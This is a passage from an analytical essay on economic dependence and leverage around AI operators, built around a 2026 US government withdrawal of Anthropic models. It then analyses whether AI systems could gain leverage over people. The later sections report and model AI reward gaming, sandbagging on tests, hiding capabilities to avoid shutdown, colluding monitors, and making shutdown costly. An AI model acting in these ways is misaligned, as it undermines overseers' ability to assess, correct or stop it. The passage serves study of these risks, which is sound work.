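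On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

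Only scattered reports describe what customers did in the meantime. Developers who had been trying Fable went back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older Opus models, which The Next Web's *Anthropic Fable 5 vs OpenAI GPT 5.5 benchmark comparison* calls a significant downgrade for coding. Cosmic, a software firm whose customers run AI agents on its platform, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved every agent from Fable to Opus 4.8 automatically and without downtime. The organisations using Mythos probably lost more, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. None seems to have published an account of how it managed.

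Fable had been on sale for only three days when customers lost it, so no firm had reorganised its work around it, let staff forget how to manage without it or stored years of records in it. The episode shows how quickly customers can return to a tool they used the week before, but it is little evidence of what they would lose if an operator withdrew a model they had used for two years.

### A sole source

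When only one party can supply what a goal requires, the dependent party's disagreement point is to go without. Anthropic depended on the Commerce Department in this way. The company had the models, staff, computers and customers, but it also needed permission. Only one government could give that, so a second cloud company or another investor would not have helped.

To regain that permission, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, computing capacity for its research and advance copies of reports on threats. Anthropic would probably have done some of this anyway, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly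 two years and its chief executive had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The order therefore secured at most these concessions, and may have secured far fewer.

Anthropic also had some bargaining power. Rozenshtein observed that the government wanted a quick settlement too, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Those alternatives made withholding permission less useful to the government. Alternatives normally help the weaker party by giving it somewhere else to go, but Anthropic had no other source of permission.

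The order may also have influenced OpenAI, which never received one. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, which its chief executive called "bad news". A wider release followed in July, after the government approved it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind such requests. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but it fits the distinction between social power and leverage, since a threat changes behaviour only if the other party believes it.

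The government's role soon went beyond release dates. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that the government began to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. If the report is right, the government took over part of the operators' position as sole sources for organisations that wanted early access.

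An operator can impose terms that some customers dislike if they can't get its product elsewhere. Anthropic was the only source of Fable, so when it launched the model it was able to require customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this carried "real costs for us with customers" and said it needed the data to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

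The next-best model limits such demands. If the example firm gained 40,000 euros a year from Fable and 35,000 from Opus at the same price, it would give up at most 5,000 euros' worth of privacy, money or convenience a year to use Fable instead of Opus. The operator of the best model is the sole source only of that model's advantage over the runner-up, unless the customer can't reach its goal without that advantage. A security team looking for flaws that no other model can find might be in that position.

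### Rivals that share a supplier

Customers who use two operators to avoid depending on a sole source may be less protected than they seem. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, so a customer can have a choice of products that all depend on one company. The example firm is in this position for its tax returns, because agents A and B both run on cloud C.

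A calculation shows how much protection the shared cloud removes. Suppose A, B and C each fail independently on 1 per cent of days. If the firm had only A, it would be unable to draft returns on about 2 per cent of days, or seven days a year. Adding B on the same cloud reduces this to

$$1-0.99\times(1-0.01^2)\approx 1.01\%$$

or just under four days a year. If B ran on a separate cloud that was equally reliable, both routes would be down together on only 0.04 per cent of days, or about three and a half hours a year. The second agent alone removes roughly half the risk, and the second cloud removes almost all the rest.

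The same structure affects prices as well as failures. If C charged only A's operator more, that operator could hardly pass the increase on, because the firm would send its returns to B. If C charged both operators more, both could raise their prices, and the firm couldn't avoid the increase by switching between them. C therefore has more leverage over the firm than either operator does, even though it doesn't bill the firm directly.

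The June withdrawal involved the same structure with the layers reversed. Customers could get Fable directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Writing $D$, $W$, $G$ and $M$ for these four routes, $F$ for Anthropic's model and $U$ for permission from the US government, access required

$$(D\vee W\vee G\vee M)\wedge F\wedge U$$

A customer with accounts at all four companies would still have lost access to Fable, because the model itself was unavailable. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, also had to suspend Fable for everyone and didn't know whether access would return.

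How much a backup model protects an operator depends on what it shares with the original. Cosmic's move to Opus 4.8 worked because the order named only two models. If the order had covered everything Anthropic sells, Cosmic would have lost Opus too. Moving to GPT-5.5 removed the dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government, which two weeks later asked OpenAI to limit its next model.

A firm may not know which of its tools depend on a given model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have to control access to a restricted model, both by direct login and through internal tools and autonomous agents that send it requests. To comply, a company would first have to find those connections, which are unseen dependences like the example firm's dependence on C.

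Amazon's part in the episode shows that dependence networks leave out the power to harm. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models, so a dependence network would show Anthropic needing it in several ways. No evidence suggests that Amazon threatened to withhold any of this. It affected Anthropic through a report by Amazon's researchers, and The Next Web mentions reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped to trigger the government's review. Because the arrows in a dependence network record who can help, a party that can only do harm does not appear. A full account of power over an operator would need a second kind of arrow for parties that could hurt it, such as regulators' informants, hackers and courts.

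### Go-betweens

Someone who asks an AI agent to find an accountant sees the accountants the agent suggests, and an accountant can reach that person only through the agent. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with earlier online intermediaries. A search engine ranks existing pages and the user chooses one, whereas an agent that completes a task makes the choice itself. Any links the agent adds only show where the answer came from.

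When many people use the same agent to find a service, both they and the service's providers depend on the agent's operator. Suppose 600 people a year in a town look for an accountant, and 500 of them ask the same agent. An accountant whom the agent never suggests loses access to five-sixths of potential new clients. The operator loses almost nothing by dropping one accountant out of fifty, because users still get an answer. It could therefore charge accountants to be suggested.

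Competition between agents only partly weakens this leverage when each user consults only one agent. If ten agents each had 50 of those users, an accountant would need to be listed by all ten to reach everybody, because each operator would be the only way to reach its own 50. The accountant would be less dependent on each operator if users consulted two agents or searched for themselves, since an accountant missing from one list could still reach them another way.

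The evidence so far shows that go-betweens divert visitors. A Reuters Institute report cited by Rondina and colleagues found that visits from Google searches to 2,500 websites fell by about 30 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. Publishers expected search traffic to fall by 43 per cent over the following three years. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and search engines that write answers, and agents that shop or book for people are still uncommon. A fall in visits becomes leverage only when an operator demands something in return for restoring them. Rondina and colleagues suggest that agents could steer shoppers towards sellers who pay, but they don't report observing this.

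Websites can also withhold articles, prices and reviews that agents need. But the dependence is unequal, as it is between an operator and its thousand customers. An agent can do without any one website, while a website may not survive losing a third of its visitors. Websites would have to act together to have much leverage, and encyclopedias and forums that aim to reach everyone have the least reason to block agents.

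Cosmic had a modest influence as a go-between in June. When Fable returned, Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers switched them back, so those who did nothing kept using the model Cosmic had chosen. Cosmic also spared customers almost all the disruption of the withdrawal, because they didn't have to find a replacement themselves. Such a go-between reduces a customer's dependence on any one operator but creates a new dependence on itself. The exchange is good if customers can check the go-between's choice and reverse it, as Cosmic's customers could with a single setting.

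### Lock-in

Operators can win customers with good terms and make the terms harder once leaving has become expensive. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, trace this "invest then harvest" pattern to a 1988 paper by the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro. Suppose the example firm is choosing an operator for client queries for two years. Serving it costs any operator 2,000 euros a year, and after the first year, changing operators would cost the firm 6,000 euros in lost records and retraining. A rival in the second year can't go below 2,000 euros without making a loss, so the firm's existing operator can charge

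$$2{,}000+6{,}000=8{,}000$$

and keep the firm. All operators know this in advance and compete for the firm in the first year. They would be willing to go as low as −4,000 euros, meaning that they would pay the firm to sign up, because they can recover the money in the second year. The firm would then pay 4,000 euros over the two years, which is exactly what serving it costs.

In this simple version, lock-in changes when the firm pays but not how much it pays in total. This result depends on conditions that often don't hold. If the first year can be free but no operator will pay customers to join, the firm pays 8,000 euros in total, twice the cost. If the manager doesn't foresee the second-year price, she may choose an operator with an attractive trial and a high switching cost over one that would be cheaper in the long run. An operator could also profit from lock-in by weakening privacy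 or reducing support, which the manager may find harder to predict than a price.

Fable's prices look a little like this pattern. Anthropic first included the model in its subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June. After the withdrawal, it included Fable for up to half of subscribers' weekly usage limits until 7 July, then charged for it through usage credits. But a few days' use creates few switching costs, and limited computing capacity could also explain the prices. The technology site Techzine reports that the model places a heavy load on Anthropic's computers and that the company has tied its availability to capacity. To show harvesting, a researcher would need to find that long-standing customers pay more, or accept worse terms, than new customers who cost the same to serve.

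Switching costs for AI come partly from the work customers put into adapting to a particular model. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that applications adapted to one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another. A firm that has spent a year adjusting an agent's instructions to correct its mistakes may have to start again with a model that makes different mistakes. Lost skills also make switching harder, because staff who can no longer do the work themselves can't cover for the agent while the firm changes models.

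Lock-in can also affect how safe a service is. Burnat and Davidson model an operator that chooses how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that chooses how closely to monitor the service. If the customer finds evidence of harm, it can recover part of its loss, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. A switching cost $s$ makes that threat weaker and reduces the recoverable share from $\delta$ to

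$$\delta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\delta}{1+s}$$

A customer that expects to recover little monitors less. The operator, which pays penalties only when someone finds evidence, then spends less on prevention. With their example values, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the operator does nothing to prevent it, and the model gives these results:

| Setting | Switching cost $s$ | Customer's monitoring | Operator's prevention | Probability of harm |
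|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to leave, no independent audit | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Cheaper to leave, no independent audit | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Cheaper to leave, with an independent audit | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Making it easier to leave reduces the harm by about a quarter, and adding an audit eliminates it. Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is nothing left to find. The table shows why a locked-in customer may receive worse service even if the price never rises. Burnat and Davidson chose the values for illustration, so the table doesn't predict how much harm either remedy would prevent.

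Stored history is the form of lock-in most specific to AI. Dorri and Zwick argue that a relationship becomes unequal when one side can remember it far better than the other. An assistant that has kept five years of a person's letters, plans and mistakes is worth more to that person than an equally capable new one, so in Emerson's terms, staying makes the person's alternatives worse. The example firm depends on A for client queries in this way. Dorri and Zwick's argument is conceptual, so how much people would pay to keep such a history remains unmeasured.

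Memory also gives an operator a second kind of power, as in their scenario of the provider that uses archived conversations against a loan applicant. The provider would keep that power even if the applicant left, so it needs a different remedy from lock-in. Letting customers take a usable copy of their history to a rival would reduce lock-in, but the first operator could still use the original against them. Deleting the original would prevent that, though customers who hadn't kept a copy would lose their history.

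### How an operator could make others more dependent

Lock-in often grows without anyone planning it, but an operator could also try to increase the need for its services. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi describe five ways for one agent to make another depend on it more, or at least believe that it does:

| Strategy | Evidence about AI operators |
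|---|---|
| Take away a skill or resource, or make the other party think it has lost one | The effect has occurred, since some AI users fail to learn skills and websites that offer free answers lose visitors. No sign that operators intended it |
| Give the other party a goal it can't reach alone | The effect has occurred, since about a fifth of people who use AI at work have taken on tasks they would not otherwise have done. No sign that operators chose those tasks for this purpose |
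| Make competitors seem less able or less willing | No clear case found |
| Seem more able and willing oneself | Observed: Anthropic advertises Mythos as better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities |
| Make one's presence and qualities known | Observed: Anthropic put Fable in its subscriptions and on three companies' clouds |

The two strategies with clear examples are ordinary marketing, and they can serve customers well if the claims are true. The first two strategies are more troubling but harder to establish, because Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the same changes can come from third parties, the environment or the dependent agent itself. A programmer who forgets how to code may have been badly served by an operator, or may have decided to spend the time on something else. Usage data alone could not reveal the operator's intention, but internal documents could, for example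 if they showed that the operator had rejected a design because it would teach users more and they would then need the operator less.

In June, Anthropic said publicly that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It wanted the government to see Fable as replaceable, so that banning it would seem pointless, but it also wanted customers to see Fable as the best model. Both claims could be true, since the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find. Still, an operator that depends on both a government and customers may have to give them opposite impressions, even though each can hear what it tells the other.

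### A buyer that presses an operator

Dependence can also give a customer leverage over an operator. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, the department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would have required anyone doing business with the US military to stop dealing with Anthropic.

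This threat put far more revenue at risk than the department's own contract. In a hypothetical case where the department provided 1 per cent of an operator's revenue and the department's contractors another 10 per cent, the label would endanger eleven times as much revenue as cancelling the contract. An ordinary customer, however large, can usually withdraw only its own business. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large companies can influence the suppliers of models and computing, while individual consumers matter mainly through their combined behaviour.

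The department depended on Anthropic too. A senior official told Axios in February that disentangling its systems from the company's would be very painful, which is consistent with lock-in. But the department had an alternative in OpenAI, which signed its own contract to work on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

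Anthropic rejected the terms, lost the customer and went to court. The two sides were still disputing the label in the summer. The department had social power over Anthropic because it could damage the company's business, but it lacked the leverage to change the company's conditions. The department may have had more effect on other companies. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic, though this argument again rests on the order of events.

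The government seems to have obtained more from Anthropic in June, when it controlled whether the company could offer two models to anyone. Control over permission may therefore give more leverage than a large contract, but the demands also differed. Anthropic could improve a classifier without abandoning a principle, whereas accepting the military's terms would have meant giving up limits it had publicly defended. It's therefore unclear from these two cases whether the government's threats or its demands explain the different results.

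The export order and the dispute over military contracts may be connected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it is hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the order. If the order was partly a punishment, the government used its power over exports to win the contract dispute, much as the printer's owner in Carabelea and colleagues' example used someone's need for a document to get help with negotiating. The government implicitly denied this by presenting the order as a response to a security threat, and no public information settles the matter.

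### Do competition and open models keep leverage small?

An economist might reply that customers have little to worry about because the AI market is competitive. Operators release new models every few months, prices for smaller models are falling, and anyone can download capable models with public weights (the numbers that make up a model). The events of June give this argument some support. Developers switched to other models within days, Cosmic moved its customers without downtime, and Anthropic's own tests showed that several rivals matched Fable on the disputed tasks. An operator that tried to exploit those customers would probably have lost many of them.

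Prices can fall without reducing an operator's leverage from lock-in. Suppose B's operator became able to answer the example firm's client queries for 10,000 euros a year, and switching to B cost the firm the equivalent of 6,000 euros a year. A's operator could then charge up to 16,000 euros. If B's price fell to 4,000 euros, A's operator could charge only up to 10,000. The firm would pay over a third less, but A's operator could still charge 6,000 euros more than its rival because the cost of switching would not have changed. A better sign of low leverage than falling prices would be that customers change operators when a rival offers better terms.

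Prices have also fallen unevenly. Techzine reports that Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 and Hy3 are very cheap, but suggests that this is not true of the largest models and that the price war is over for now. Customers have many alternatives if a small model can do their work, but few if they need the most capable model available, and the US government has power over the companies that own those few.

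Open weights help most against an operator or government that wants to withdraw a model. The June order worked because Fable's weights stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled or could instruct. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's later framework for advanced models leaves out open models, although it is still unclear what the government will do about Chinese ones. If several companies host the same open model, a customer can also switch hosts without adjusting its instructions to a new model's quirks.

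But a downloaded model still has to run somewhere. A phone can run a small translation model, but a small accountancy firm could not run a very large model in its office and would have to rent computers, perhaps from C. Open weights would then free the firm from A's operator but leave it just as dependent on the cloud company, and they would not move its client history. Rondina and colleagues similarly argue that open models and smaller providers change who may stand between users and websites but do not remove the need for a go-between.

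The reply is therefore strongest for customers who use AI for ordinary tasks, keep their own records and could move to a model from another operator on another cloud. Operators probably have little leverage over these customers, and events in June showed that they can cope with a sudden withdrawal. The reply is weakest for customers who have left their history with one operator, reach the market through one agent or need a capability that only one model has. A customer can belong to both groups, as the example firm does with its tax returns and its client queries.

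## Could AI systems themselves gain leverage over people?

The example firm needs agent A as much as it needs A's operator, but only the operator sets a price. A could set one only if it were a party in its own right rather than the operator's tool.

### When an AI system counts as a party

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI system as having preferences if what it reliably does looks like the pursuit of goals, whether or not it has feelings or any other inner life. The system counts as a party separate from the people who run it if those goals can differ from the ones its developers intended. If A does whatever its operator instructs, the operator is the party and A is a tool. But if A reliably steered clients, against its instructions, towards choices that kept it in service, it would need its own node in the network.

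Experiments suggest that such differences can arise. Mohseni, writing in November 2026, treats them as already observed and cites studies published up to 2025. Some trained systems pursued a measured score at the expense of the task it was supposed to reflect, and researchers have got language models to deliberately underperform on ability tests. Researchers set up many of these situations to see whether the behaviour was possible, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. None of the results shows a deployed system withholding its work until people met a demand.

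If AI systems remain tools, Mohseni's analysis still applies, but the other party is the people who control the AI rather than the AI itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to remain tools because people set their goals. The question then is how much the people in control care about everyone else.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If A filled the firm's client records with errors, the firm would lose some control over its business, even though A gained nothing and asked for nothing. Many of the harms people fear from AI are of this kind and involve no leverage.

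### A model of exchange between people and AI

Some economists, company heads and legal scholars hope that people and AI will need each other, so that both keep gaining from the relationship. Mohseni tests this hope with a bargaining model. People and AI divide one unit of resources, which could stand for land, energy and materials. People get a share $x$, which gives them a payoff of

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}$$

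where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1-e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. Mohseni calls this the baseline. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before, because $4\times\tfrac14=1$.

People also supply things that the AI needs, such as labour and working institutions, and sustaining that supply takes a minimum share $\bar x$. An AI that doesn't care about people values only its own output:

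$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x\ge\bar x\\ \kappa\,\theta\,(1-x) & \text{if } x<\bar x\end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and the fraction $\theta$ is its independence from people. At $\theta=0$ the AI can produce nothing without people, and at $\theta=1$ it can produce as much without them as with them.

Suppose that $\kappa$ is 100 and that a tenth of the resources sustains what people supply. An AI with an independence of 0.6 could produce 60 alone. If it gave people a quarter of the resources, it would produce 75, so it would be better off dealing with them. With an independence of 0.8, it could produce 80 alone and would refuse to give up a quarter. In general, a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

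$$\theta<1-\max(\bar x,\,x_h)$$

where $x_h$ is the share people need to reach their baseline. In this case $x_h$ is 0.25 and $\bar x$ is 0.1, so exchange alone can keep people at their old standard only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. Capability does not appear in the condition. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but it also produces more without them, and the two effects cancel out.

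Even below 0.75, people may not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and for people this can be worse than life before AI. The model writes it as $(1-\delta)$ times the baseline, where $\delta$ is the fraction they lose if bargaining fails. They could lose it in a war, but also because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Here is the same case with $\delta$ set at 0.5 and people's payoff before AI set at 100:

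| AI's independence | AI's output without people | Largest share it would give people | People's payoff at that share | People's payoff if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 0.70 | 149 | 52 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 0.40 | 126 | 52 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 0.20 | 87 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 95 | None | 50 (no agreement) | 50 (no agreement) |

In the last column, the AI gives people only the tenth that keeps them working. People accept because having no agreement would leave them slightly worse off. So an AI that depends heavily on people can still leave them much poorer than before if it bargains well enough. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. The condition on independence held in 62.3 per cent of them, but people ended up above their baseline without help from alignment in only 36.8 per cent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power.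 These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

People also have leverage if they can hurt the AI when bargaining fails. Let $\gamma$ be the damage they can do, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The most the AI would give up then rises from $1-\theta$ to $1-\theta+\gamma$. At an independence of 0.9, people would need to be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of the AI's output to secure their quarter. They would have leverage, but the AI would be better off if they didn't exist. A fixed amount of damage also matters less as the AI produces more. For example, 15 units is 15 per cent of an output of 100, but 0.15 per cent of an output of 10,000.

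Without either kind of leverage, people depend on the AI's alignment, which is the weight $\alpha$ it gives to their payoff relative to its own output. For a fully independent AI, Mohseni shows that the weight must be at least

$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+0.63}$$

With $x_h$ at 0.25, the requirement is about 0.80 for a capability of 10 and 0.997 for a capability of 1,000. These numbers depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's. It does not approach 1 if the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if people's productivity with resources grows as fast as the AI's capability.

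### Does independence grow with capability?

Mohseni proves the condition on independence but only assumes that AI will eventually violate it. The argument assumes that independence will rise with capability and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to the AI's output. It also assumes that the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from a failed bargain will grow. Without these trends, the model would still hold, but its implications would be much more comforting.

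AI systems now depend on people for almost everything. They need electricity, chips, buildings, repairs and permission to run. This is an AND-dependence, because losing any one of these would stop the system. In June 2026, all of Fable 5's users lost access to it because of a single government letter. If everyone in power stations, chip factories and data centres stopped working, no AI system could keep itself running for long.

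According to Mohseni, this dependence would end if AI could do all the work that people do and robots took over the whole supply chain for computing. Better reasoning would not necessarily lead to robots taking over the supply chain. A system could outperform every mathematician and still need somebody to replace an electrical transformer. New tasks for people might also keep appearing, so independence might never reach 1. Mohseni does not estimate its current value, but recommends that researchers monitor how much of what AI needs still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

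The threshold also depends on how productive AI makes resources. If AI made them twenty times as productive instead of four times, people would need only a twentieth of them to match their old standard. Sustaining their work would still take a tenth, so that larger share would set the limit, and exchange could protect them up to an independence of 0.9.

### Bargaining with a party that is getting stronger

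If people expect to lose their leverage, they may want to stop AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period model, people choose after the first period either to halt the move to a more capable and independent AI and keep their current agreement, or to let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position.

Both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could commit to a fair division later. But once the AI no longer needs people, it has less reason to keep that promise. People who foresee this will halt, and both sides will lose the potential gains. In Mohseni's numerical example, these wasteful halts occur in 65 per cent of the later situations when the AI has no alignment. They occur in 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because a partly aligned AI already gives people a good deal, so they have more to lose. They disappear at an alignment of 0.998. Mohseni therefore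 recommends starting early on ways to bind AI to future terms, since people will have less say over those terms later.

People also have to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, and that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI. If tests catch 30 per cent of systems that hide their abilities, hiding has an expected value of 7, and a capable AI gains from hiding as long as the downsides of doing so add up to less than 7. Mohseni proves that all capable systems will then hide, including the well-aligned ones, provided capable systems are not too common. Under such a rule, people could infer little about an AI's capability from a poor test result, and nothing about whether it means people well from evidence that it is hiding its abilities. The proof assumes that the AI understands the rule and plans around it, which is a much stronger assumption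 than that it sometimes underperforms when researchers prompt it to.

### When switching off costs too much

In the two-period model, people who halt keep everything they already have. In practice, they may have to give up something they have come to rely on. Suppose the example firm's manager suspects that A has a fault that could lead to 200,000 euros in claims from clients. Stopping A for a month costs the firm 4,000 euros if experienced staff can cover. It is then worth stopping A if the chance of a fault is above

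$$\frac{4{,}000}{200{,}000}=2\%$$

If those staff have left, and stopping A costs 20,000 euros, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. A manager who puts it at 5 per cent would stop A in the first situation and leave it running in the second, even though her contract gives her the same right to stop it in both.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives several reasons why people in charge might not take a system offline even when they see that they should. A company may need it for revenue, or essential services may run on it. Managers may also have staked their reputations on the project and be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, and argues that competition will push companies and armies to depend on AI in this way whether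 or not they want to give up authority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about AI built into electricity, communications and finance. These are all arguments about what could happen, and none measures the effects of shutting down an actual system.

Organisations can partly control this cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. For the example firm, spending a few thousand euros a year to keep one employee in practice could bring the threshold back down to 2 per cent. The article also warns that stopping one component may not stop the process it belongs to. If A had already sent wrong figures to the clients' agents, those agents could keep using them after A was switched off.

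An AI system would gain leverage over people if it acted to make switching it off more disruptive, for example by discouraging staff from learning the work, or if it offered to keep working only on certain terms. Disruption alone doesn't give the system leverage. Shutting down a power grid is also disruptive, but the grid can't set terms for staying on. In most cases the AI system's operator gains the leverage.

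### Many copies, one node

Stopping one copy of a model achieves little if other copies carry on, so it matters whether the copies are one agent or several. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This method is difficult to apply because developers can copy a model with or without its instructions and conversation history, and observers have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

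A dependence network can avoid part of this problem because it can treat copies as one node for some purposes and as many for others. When the government ordered Fable's withdrawal, every instance stopped, so the instances were a single node in the customers' supply. If a thousand firms each give their own copy different instructions and negotiate with each other, the copies are separate nodes in that negotiation. They would bargain as one party only if they pursued a shared goal across conversations.

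Copies of a model can make the same mistakes without coordinating. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse one good borrower in a thousand. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, all three refuse one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that this makes trying another place much weaker protection than it appears, and that the harm can fall repeatedly on the same people.

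Using different models helps less than expected because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers agreed with each other more than with the truth, especially among larger models and those from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting providers can overstate the diversity of a set of models. A removal test that deleted one model at a time would not detect these shared errors, because the replacement might make the same mistake.

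The share of resources people can bargain for also depends on whether copies of an AI act together. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs that compete to work with people bid up the human share to as much as $1-\theta$. At an independence ($\theta$) of 0.6, people would get 40 per cent of the resources, compared with 10 per cent from a single AI with nearly all the bargaining power. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as one party, in which case even millions of them would not compete.

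Copies can also change over time as developers modify and replace them. Suppose aligned versions leave people a quarter of the resources, misaligned versions leave them nothing, and whichever keeps more spreads faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take away 40 per cent of what they hold, misaligned versions lose 20 per cent on average. They still keep more than aligned versions, so they spread. If monitors catch 80 per cent, the average loss rises to 32 per cent, and misaligned versions die out because they now keep less than aligned ones.

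This changes if the monitors belong to the same population of AIs, because misaligned monitors catch nobody. With the same numbers, misaligned versions take over once they exceed a share of

$$1-\frac{0.25}{0.32}\approx 22\%$$

Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Developers can also choose which versions to keep, as breeders do with animals, which counts as a penalty in the model. The result is a serious concern only if versions that serve people badly can gain resources faster than developers and customers abandon them.

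### Which people keep leverage?

So far the model has treated humanity as one party, but an AI that needs human help doesn't need it from everyone. If several identical groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets only its disagreement point, however much the AI needs what they supply. The peasants who sold their labour to one landowner had the same problem until they all joined the union.

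Those who control something scarce do much better in Mohseni's example, where 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. With no alignment, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. When independence is 0.5, the majority needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline. But the example also assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Those assumptions explain the gap, because with the elite's values for both, the majority would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

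Controlling chips and data centres might therefore preserve human leverage over AI but do little for most people. It would add to the leverage that operators and their suppliers already have over their customers.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to states, economies and cultures. They argue that these have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of them could function without people. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. This dependence limited even dictators, who still need human guards willing to follow orders.

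Suppose a state raises 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing wages. If half its workers strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply 90 per cent of the revenue and taxes on wages 10 per cent, the same strike costs the state only 5 per cent. The law may not have changed, but the workers have lost most of their financial leverage over the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

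In a dependence network, the arrows from institutions to people would disappear, but people would still depend on institutions for income, safety and courts. This can happen even if no AI seeks power, because each firm or ministry can adopt whatever works best, and those that refuse fall behind. People might stay rich but lose their influence ("relative disempowerment," in Kulveit and colleagues' terms), or they might eventually struggle to afford food and land ("absolute disempowerment").

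They expect attempts to repair one institution to put more strain on another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its believers has usually died out with them but could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even though people still nominally do it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI with a correctly specified aim of promoting human welfare might find it rational to leave people with formal authority that has no force.

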